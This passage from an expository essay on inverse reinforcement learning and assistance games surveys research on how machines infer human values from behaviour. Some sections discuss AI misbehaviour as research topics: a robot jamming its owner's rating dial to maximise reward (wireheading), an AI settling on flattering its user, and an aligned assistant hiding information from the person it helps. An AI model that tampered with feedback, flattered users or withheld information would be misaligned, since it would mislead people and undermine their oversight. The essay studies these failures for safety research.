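The kitchen route is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 under the true rewards and 1.7 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.8 under the new ones. The direct route is worth 0.5 under both, so the owner always goes to the kitchen. Under the new rewards, though, the owner loves cold corridors and puts up with coffee to walk down one. A robot couldn't tell which rewards are the true ones, however many mornings it watched.

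Shaping doesn't change which route is best, because the reward it adds when a route enters a state cancels, after discounting, the reward it subtracts when the route leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, rescaling is the only other change to the rewards guaranteed to do so.

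An observer who knows how noisy an agent's choices are can learn more from them than from perfect choices. In the most common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of noise. If λ = 0.1 and Q is 0.8 for the kitchen route and 0.5 for the alternative, the owner takes the kitchen route on about 95% of mornings. The observer can work out from that frequency that the kitchen route is better by 0.3, whereas a perfect optimiser's choices would show only that it is better. The observer still can't rule out the false reward function, which has the same gap of 0.3 and so predicts the same 95%.

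Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much stays hidden. They proved that for any long-run values v(s) one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state and the sum runs over all of them. In a world with ten states and four actions there are 40 rewards to find. Behaviour supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 30 numbers, so ten remain free.

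Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economic models of choice over time lead to the same formula for the probability of an action. In those models the person makes no errors, so the remaining 5% of mornings reflect something the owner knows and the observer doesn't, such as a headache. Rawat and Rust count the fact that many reward functions can explain the same choices among the foundational challenges that economics and inverse reinforcement learning still face.

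Other recent work generalises the limit but does not remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite lists of states to continuous ones, where behaviour does not determine potential shaping or the rewards of events that never happen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says that the limit holds "regardless of how rich the data is". Two papers choose one reward function from the set that fits the behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, a convention that fixes the free numbers, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers functions with a simple mathematical structure. These choices help with computation, but the owner's behaviour is no evidence that the chosen function is the true one.

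### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether this ambiguity does any harm. If all the reward functions that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in the intended use, the learner can safely pick any of them.

Planning for the same person in the same environment passes this test. A robot that wrongly infers that its owner loves corridors will still guide its owner to the kitchen and the coffee. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that, after a small number of rounds, its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it copied, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never identifies that function. In the largest published application that Rawat and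 Rust know of, Google Maps fitted a model of drivers' route preferences to 110 million trips and improved its route quality by 16 to 24%. The model recommends routes on the same roads those drivers used, so it can do well without identifying exactly why they preferred certain routes.

Suppose that builders close the kitchen, and the corridor now leads round to the desk with no coffee on the way. By the true rewards, the owner should go straight to the desk, which is worth 0.5, while the corridor is worth −0.1. A robot that has learned a reward of 1.7 for taking the corridor will recommend the corridor, because the 1.7 includes a hidden extra reward for reaching the kitchen. The robot could try to avoid this by recording a separate reward for each combination of an action and the place it leads to. Shaping would then be harmless, but nobody in the old flat ever took the corridor from the bed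 straight to the desk, so the owner's behaviour gives no evidence about the reward for that move.

Even if every outcome has occurred before, the robot may be unable to tell what an action is worth once the environment changes. Suppose the owner uses a drinks machine that delivers coffee or tea with equal probability, and the robot works out that pressing the button is worth 0.5. Coffee might be worth 1 and tea 0, or the reverse, or coffee 100 and tea −99. If an engineer resets the machine to deliver tea nine times in ten, pressing the button is worth 0.1, 0.9 or −79.1, respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever expected rewards are chosen for the situations in which the new environment works differently, some reward function matches them and also fits everything the person did in the old one. This holds for rewards that can depend on the next state. If they depend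 only on the current state and action, the result is less extreme, but the corridor problem remains.

So even an unlimited record of optimal behaviour in one environment gives no guarantee about another. This seriously restricts Russell's third premise, because a capable machine would change the environment by acting.

### The same values in different circumstances

A robot can also detect a false reward function by watching what people do when circumstances change. Suppose it watches a second person who has the same reward function but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. For her the kitchen route is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 and the direct route 0.5, so she goes to the kitchen on only 27% of mornings. Under the false reward function the kitchen route would be worth 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, and she would take it on 99.9% of mornings. A few weeks of watching her would be enough for the robot to tell which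 reward function is false.

The robot can even calculate the answer. Let c be the value of the coffee and d the difference in immediate reward between the corridor and the direct route. The two people's choices reveal gaps of 0.3 and −0.1, so

0.9c + d = 0.3 and 0.5c + d = −0.1,

which gives c = 1 and d = −0.6, the true values. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two people share a reward function but differ in their discount rates or environments, and no shaping in one case can pass for shaping in the other (except for a constant), then their behaviour determines the reward function up to the addition of a constant. With unlimited data, a learner could achieve convergence in belief.

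The theorem assumes that the machine knows the amount of noise, the discount rates and the effects of every action, and that the two people want exactly the same things. The estimate can also be very sensitive to measurement error. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the robot would have to divide the difference between the two gaps by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in that difference would change the estimated value of coffee by a whole cup's worth.

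*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition with an equivalent one that is easier to check, based on the rank of a matrix. The little flat fails this test when only patience varies, because the owner has a choice in just one of the three states. The two people's mornings determine the value of coffee relative to the corridor, but they can't reveal a bonus shared by both ways of leaving bed.

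Rolland and colleagues also found a case that observing more people cannot resolve. It arises when some part of the world, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. If someone loves sunshine, a sunny day makes every option better by the same amount, so their love of sunshine doesn't affect any of their choices. Most people would still count it among their values. If a machine could change something people have always had to take as given, their past behaviour would not reveal how much they care about it.

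Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments itself. In their most powerful version, it can make any action lead anywhere, and it proceeds in two stages:

1. It finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, giving the agent a choice between two states at a time. One experiment can test many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.
2. In every other state it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble, with probability α of the worst state and 1 − α of the best. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from worst to best. The learner finds this point by repeatedly halving the range of α, for all states at once.

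The number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For a thousand states and an error of one part in a thousand, it is about 30. The learner recovers everything except the units, which is as close to full convergence in belief as behaviour allows.

These experiments would be unrealistic with people. The theorem concerns what people do, not what they say when asked, so the learner would have to put them in situations where they could really end up in the worst state of all. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can arrange the agent's environment at will. They also tested a learner that could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5, even for the best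 method they tried. They report that using a series of mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was an effective way to find the true one.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

A machine may not need the true reward function if it can learn to act well in whatever situations come up. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) adopts this weaker goal for agents who respond to one another. Because the exact reward function sometimes can't be recovered from a single pair of policies, the paper looks for one that approximately preserves the agents' best responses. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) takes a similar approach for one person and a long series of tasks.

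They split the reward in each task into two parts. The machine is given R, the part specific to the task. The other part, θ*, belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ* would reward courteous driving. A car given only R may park perfectly but block in the cars beside it, a small example of Russell's concern about objectives that leave things out.

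The tasks may come in any order, even one designed to cause trouble. For each task the machine proposes a policy. If that policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, by the person's standards, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. Amin and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however many tasks there are. Here d is the number of features on which the person's reward depends, and each feature has a weight between −1 and 1.

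In the proof, the machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every θ it hasn't ruled out, and acts as if the centre were the true θ*. A mistake shows that θ* lies on one side of a cut through the centre, so the machine discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With ten features, each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4%. A small region around θ* always survives the cuts, so the volume can't shrink for ever and the mistakes must end.

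With ten features and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. With a thousand features, it is about 14 million. A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but Amin and colleagues also show that in the worst case any algorithm will make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

This theorem shows that the machine's behaviour converges, up to the tolerance ε. The number of mistakes is limited, so average regret falls to ε or below in the long run. The machine's beliefs about θ* need not converge. If the same task comes up every day, the machine repeats what the person showed it and learns nothing more about θ*. If it could choose the tasks, it could also identify θ* by a search like the one with gambles.

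The theorem also provides only a weak bound on harm. Suppose −1 on the scale stands for the 10,000-cup kitchen fire. For the loss of one cup to count as a mistake, ε must then be no more than 0.0001, which raises the limit to about 2,600 mistakes with ten features. The theorem counts a fire and a lost cup as one mistake each, and it allows a mistake to come after twenty faultless years, when the machine is given an unfamiliar task.

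The harm a mistake does depends on when the person catches it. If the person checks each proposed policy before the machine carries it out, a mistake wastes only some time and attention. Amin and colleagues also analyse a more practical version, in which the machine acts and the person objects to particular steps. In that version, the harm may happen before the person objects, and the limit on mistakes is higher by an extra factor of 1/ε².

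Both versions rely on the person to judge the machine's policies. Amin and colleagues suggest that a poor policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice that it is poor. That is reasonable for a badly made coffee, but a robot that cooks with a slow poison does harm even if nobody notices. The person must also demonstrate the best policy after every mistake, even on tasks that were too hard for the machine. If the demonstration is wrong, the machine may cut away the part of the ellipsoid that contains the person's true values, and the proof then no longer limits the number of later mistakes.

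## When people's mistakes are unknown

The theorems about rational people allow for mistakes, but only random ones whose frequency is given to the machine. Real people also procrastinate, misjudge risks and do things out of habit that they wish they didn't. A machine that learns from their behaviour has to work out both what they value and how they go wrong, but it observes only the behaviour, which depends on both.

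### One smoker, two explanations

A colleague offers a man a cigarette after lunch every day, and he accepts 70% of the time. In the standard noisy-choice model, with refusing worth 0 and the noise level λ set to 1, he smokes with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)),

where R is the value of smoking to him. A robot that solves this for R gets ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and concludes that he likes smoking. But he may in fact prefer not to smoke, with R = −1, while a habit pushes him towards the cigarette with a strength of 1.85. The total is again 0.85, so this explanation also predicts 70%. The two explanations agree about every lunch for the rest of his life, and more data of this kind will never separate them. They disagree about how to help him, because on the first he would like a fresh packet and on the second he would like somebody to hide it.

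A robot whose rationality model leaves out habits won't notice the tie. Suppose it considers only R = 0.85 and R = −1, and gives them equal probability. Without a habit, a man with R = −1 would smoke only 27% of the time. After ten lunches and seven cigarettes, the robot calculates odds of 56 to one in favour of 0.85, and after a hundred lunches and seventy cigarettes, about 3 × 10¹⁷ to one. The true value was among its candidates, but the robot could consider it only alongside a false account of how he chooses. When the truth lies outside a Bayesian learner's hypotheses, the posterior normally concentrates on whichever hypothesis predicts the data best. These odds mean only that 0.85 predicts his smoking better than −1 does under the same false model.

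Engineers can sometimes catch such an error by comparing predictions with behaviour, but here the two match, because the false explanation predicts that the man will smoke 70% of the time, and he does. A different kind of data may not settle the question either. Suppose he spends a month in hospital without cigarettes, and afterwards accepts only 27% of the time. Most people would say that the habit had hidden his real preference, but the new data would fit equally well if the hospital stay had changed his taste from 0.85 to −1.

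A machine that acts on a false model can also get stuck with it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses this using the Berk-Nash equilibrium, a stable state in which an agent does what is best according to its model, and the resulting data give it no reason to prefer another model it can consider. In one case, an AI system can either be honest or flatter its user. When honesty is the better policy, a system with a correct model settles on honesty, but one with a misspecified model can settle on either.

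### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behavior won't recover what they value. Scientists often use this rule to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a decision procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer who knows the policy π must find the planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

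Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person in more environments can't help, although it does help with rational people. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. The person's behaviour alone can't rule out that reward function, so the machine could do very badly by the person's values.

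A theorem like this is unsurprising when the planner can be anything at all, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually removes the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy. For the smoker, these are:

- He values nothing, and his planner produces his actual behaviour whatever the rewards are.
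- He values doing exactly what he does, so each of his actual choices is worth 1 and everything else 0, and his planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- He hates doing exactly what he does, and his planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

All three are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Suppose the simplest correct explanation takes 10,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the man's policy, and a few extra lines of code turn that policy into any of the three. If those lines take 200 bits, each absurd explanation needs at most 10,200. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch how the result extends to measures of simplicity that count a program's running time as well as its length.

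A fourth construction reverses the signs. If a planner p and a reward function R explain what someone does, so do −R and a planner that treats every reward as its negative. A man who seems to want to finish his work and plan well can also be described as wanting to fail and always choosing the actions worst for that goal. Written as programs, the two explanations differ by little more than a couple of minus signs. A simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it may make one of them more probable by a modest factor, but which one depends on the programming language.

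Simplicity favours the absurd explanations only if the intended one, which people would accept as a fair account of the man's values and mistakes, is much longer. If the intended explanation were itself the 10,000-bit program, it would be simpler than the 10,200-bit absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, but they don't prove it. They point out that it would have to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. The intended explanation would therefore contain information that behaviour does not. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody can prove it without a formal definition of the intended explanation, and they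 note that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example would be that people don't value the habits they regret. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. Russell's third premise, that a machine can provably learn most human values from behaviour, therefore needs at least one normative assumption among its axioms, and the proof can't establish that this assumption is right.

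### Which errors a learner can tolerate

No model of human error will be perfect, so a great deal depends on which flaws are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test. Let f be the rationality model that the machine assumes and g the way the person really turns values into behaviour. Unlimited data lead the machine to a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R for the purpose at hand. Provided that f would be good enough if it were correct, Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when

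g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is a transformation that changes nothing that matters. If the machine has to rank all policies correctly in one environment, t may multiply the rewards by a positive number, apply potential-based shaping, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value.

A wrong noise level passes this test. If the smoker's choices are twice as noisy as the robot assumes, the robot infers every reward at half its true size but still ranks everything correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as only rescaling the reward. An unmodelled habit fails the test because it adds 1.85 to the value the robot infers for smoking. This leaves the ranking intact for a man who likes smoking, but reverses it for anyone whose true value lies between −1.85 and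 0.

A robot can also go wrong by assuming the wrong discount factor. The impatient woman in the earlier example usually skips her coffee and goes straight to her desk. A robot that assumes a factor of 0.9 instead of her 0.5 will conclude that skipping the coffee is better for her by 0.1, even with patient planning. With her actual rewards and patient planning, the coffee route is better by 0.3. Whether the robot has misjudged her interests depends on whether her impatience is a mistake or part of what she values, and deciding that requires another normative assumption.

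The test covers errors that do no harm at all. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far behaviour can depart from the model before the error in the reward function exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic and an optimistic theorem. The pessimistic one applies when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a thermostat. For any finite set of observations and any assumed model, they construct a person who fits the model almost exactly, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. Suppose a robot has recorded five thermostat settings. The constructed person is strongly drawn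 to tiny intervals around those five settings, but only if they really want a cold house. The intervals are so narrow that the overall probabilities hardly change, yet all the robot's data come from inside them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to match the data.

Their optimistic theorem gives conditions under which small errors stay small. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, then

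E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the true reward. It is zero only if the two are the same. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The theorem also assumes that a correct model would identify the reward, which leaves out the ambiguity that exists even with rational people.

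The smoker shows why this guarantee is hard to use. At his true preference of −1, the model predicts that he smokes 27% of the time, but he smokes 70% of the time, so D is about 0.40. At the robot's estimate of 0.85, the model fits perfectly and D is zero. The robot can calculate D only at its own estimate, but the theorem depends on D at his true preference, which the robot doesn't know.

The bound can also be very loose. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

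2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* the assumed and actual discount factors. With two actions, rewards up to 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 20. By comparison, the divergence between smoking 70% and 60% of the time is about 0.02.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the model was nearly right. They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land,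 and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model. But the only unknown was the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the right answer, so they could improve the model in a way that isn't possible when a person's goal is unknown.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn how a person plans. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that attributes this to a love of short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

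To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the machine knows the person's true rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, on 14-by-14 grids and trained a neural network to imitate their planning. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

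| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The planner is unknown, but some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The planner is unknown but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The planner is unknown, with no near-optimal starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The last row shows how much this depended on the extra assumption. Without it, the learner can't distinguish a person who pursues a reward from one who avoids its opposite, which is the reversal of signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. Using a neural network also lowered performance. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm achieved 98.1%, whereas the network that learned from known rewards achieved 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines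 will need an approach between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

Mistakes can even be useful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic, who had one of four reward settings depending on the weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their setting, so their behaviour provided only 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information about which setting they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead provided 0.696, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. A robot that knows a driver is short-sighted can therefore learn more from that driver than from a rational one.

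The advantage disappears when the robot's model is wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can give worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior. This happens to the smoker's robot, which starts by giving the true value a probability of one half and gives it almost none after a hundred lunches. In many of their tests, though, the robot did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it misjudged the strength. If this holds for real people, a rough catalogue of human biases would be useful.

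Chan and colleagues used simulated people because testing the method on real people would require knowing their true reward functions. Researchers could ask people what they value, but the answers may be biased too. The experiments show that a machine can recover values a programmer has put in, and that it does this better when it has a better model of the simulated person's mistakes. Testing whether a machine has found a real person's values would require assuming a standard for checking the answer.

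Most methods treat a person's way of acting as fixed, although people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward function of someone who is still learning. Its assumptions are weaker than noisy rationality, but it still needs some assumption about how the person learns.

### Asking people, and studying how they think

The simplest way to find out whether the smoker wants to smoke is to ask him. Suppose that 90% of the time, people who would rather not smoke say so, and that people who like smoking say the same thing 20% of the time, perhaps because they think they should. If the robot considers both explanations of his behaviour plausible, then hearing him say he would rather not smoke multiplies the odds that he smokes out of habit by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which is more evidence than it could get from watching him at any number of lunches.

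The gain depends on those two percentages. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speaking is an action like any other, so an observer can always explain it by a different planner, such as one that makes a contented smoker tell people what they want to hear. Trusting what someone says after reflection is therefore a normative assumption, though one that many people would accept. It also has practical limits, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

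*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds a similar assumption into a system that uses targeted explanations to correct a wrongly learned reward function. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a cup may pay attention to the path and forget about the tilt. The method assumes that the first demonstrations and the later, targeted ones come from the same reward function but different patterns of attention, so it gives each set its own rationality settings. The researchers tuned these settings with simulated human feedback, which doesn't show how well the method fits real people's attention.

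Alex Turner, a researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre in Berkeley, reviewed Russell's book in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*. He objected that Russell's approach needs a good model of human mistakes and seems very sensitive to errors in that model. He thought it more robust for a machine to predict how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and then take the action with the highest rating. This avoids having to separate values from mistakes in everything the person does. But as a reader replied, somebody still has to specify what counts as thinking about it at length.

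Cognitive science might supply evidence that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who knew how she reached it could tell which was right. A scientist who understood the smoker's brain might find that he reaches for the cigarette before any expectation of pleasure arises. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, such evidence helps only if the observer knows what the parts of the mechanism stand for. Somebody must also decide that expected pleasure, rather than the reaching, indicates what the smoker values.

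Another response is to ask for a weaker guarantee. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that an expert acts as if pursuing the same slightly wrong reward function in every environment. A robot using the learned reward then does as well in a new environment as the expert would, apart from estimation error. This limits the damage to what the expert's own mistakes would cause, which is reassuring if the expert makes few mistakes, as a good surgeon does. The smoker, whose true value for a cigarette is −1, loses 0.7 per lunch on average, and he would lose the same if a robot chose for him as well as he does. If the robot treated 0.85 as a value to maximise, he would smoke after every lunch and lose 1 each time.

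Two other papers allow for more than one explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions remain possible in new circumstances when observers can't fully determine an AI system's model of the world. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a set of feasible reward functions instead of a single estimate. For the smoker, such a set would include both 0.85 and −1 if it allowed for habits. A machine that considered both values couldn't tell from his behaviour whether to buy cigarettes, but it would have a reason to ask him first.

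## Learning what people want while helping them

If a robot asks the smoker before buying cigarettes, he knows that it will act on his answer, so he has a reason to answer carefully. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot only watches, leaves this out because it treats the person as behaving as if nobody were there. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled the robot and the person as two players in one game. They said they hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

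### The assistance game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states, S;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R;
- a rule T(s′|s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on which θ is true;
- a distribution P₀ from which chance draws the first state and θ;
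- a discount factor γ.

The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, though both know P₀. In each round both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that makes the expected total

E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

as large as possible. Nothing in this definition tells the human to teach or the robot to learn. They do so when it raises the reward they share.

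Games in which several players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, but in this one only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this lets the game be rewritten as a problem for a single planner, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

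These results don't imply that the robot's beliefs about θ converge to the true value. The robot learns about θ only to the extent that doing so increases expected reward, and the solution is optimal on average over the prior, not for every person the robot might meet.

### Paperclips, staples and the value of teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a woman who wants office supplies to illustrate the benefit of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

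Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot and makes what she likes best, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to choose this way infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
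|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever 51 is more than the value she would get from 92 items of the kind she prefers, which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 and 0.554). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

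The robot could also ask whether she wants mostly paperclips, mostly staples or a mixture. She would answer "a mixture", and it would make 50 of each, so she wouldn't lose even the 0.02. She only has to know which of the three outcomes she would like, not that her θ is 0.49.

A robot that learns nothing produces goods worth 50 on average over all values of θ. Passive observation raises this to 67.5, and teaching or asking raises it to about 67.8. So watching provides most of the benefit here, and teaching helps people whose θ is near the middle, whom the robot would otherwise misread.

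Teaching works only if both players interpret the lesson the same way. A robot that expects to be taught will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.446. If the woman was just making what she likes, this inference can permanently rule out her true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers of the opposite mismatch, in which experienced users teach a robot that expects plain demonstrations. In either case, the rationality model has to include what the person believes about the robot.

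They also tested teaching on a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A demonstrator steered for the first half of the time, and then the robot collected reward by itself. Demonstrations designed to teach did better than reward-maximising ones on all three measures, including the robot's regret. The demonstrator was a program with built-in information about how the robot would learn from it, so the result applies to ideal teachers rather than ordinary users.

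### A reward signal as evidence

People could also teach a machine by scoring what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores are the reward, and the machine tries to get the highest total. Russell gives two reasons why this won't align the machine with anyone's values. First, people may be unable to put an accurate number on an experience, even one they have just had. Second, the person giving the scores is part of the machine's environment, so the machine can get the highest total by making that person always give the top score, a failure known as wireheading.

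His remedy is to treat the number as information about reward, which he argues is all the environment can provide, rather than as reward itself. When someone gives a mark of eight, choosing that number is a human action like making coffee, and the machine should treat it as possibly noisy evidence of what the person wants.

The kitchen robot shows why this could remove the motive to tamper. It gives the coffee function a probability of 0.6 and the tea function 0.4, and its owner rates the first drink on a dial from 0 to 10. An honest rating would show which function is true, so the robot expects a reward of 1 on every later morning. If it jams the dial at 10, the reading will be 10 whichever function is true, so its posterior for coffee stays at 0.6 and it expects a reward of only 0.6 a morning. Jamming the dial lowers its expected reward by 0.4 a morning. A robot that counted the readings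 themselves as reward would get the highest possible reward from the jammed dial.

The argument requires the robot's model to include the effects of its own tampering. A robot that assumes every 10 comes from a satisfied owner will treat a 10 caused by its own jamming as evidence that the owner is satisfied. The argument also covers only tampering with the signal, so a robot may still gain by changing the person, as in the cases that Carroll and colleagues constructed.

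### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

Russell's argument rests on the classic theorem of decision theory that free information never lowers the expected reward of someone deciding alone. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proved that even an assistant with the right goals will sometimes keep information from the person it helps.

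Emmons and colleagues, who include Russell, studied games in which neither the human nor the assistant sees everything. An assistant's action counts as interference if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if someone with the first could produce the second by adding noise, without knowing the true state. They found three reasons for a perfectly aligned assistant to interfere.

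An assistant may hide information from a person because it has no better way to tell her something more important. Suppose it can't speak but can cover the kitchen clock, and it does so only when the trains aren't running. A woman who knows this rule can't see the time when the clock is covered, but she learns that there are no trains, which matters more. Emmons and colleagues show that this kind of interference can be necessary even when the human plays perfectly. They reconcile this result with the classic theorem by judging whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that some optimal solution never interferes when judged that way.

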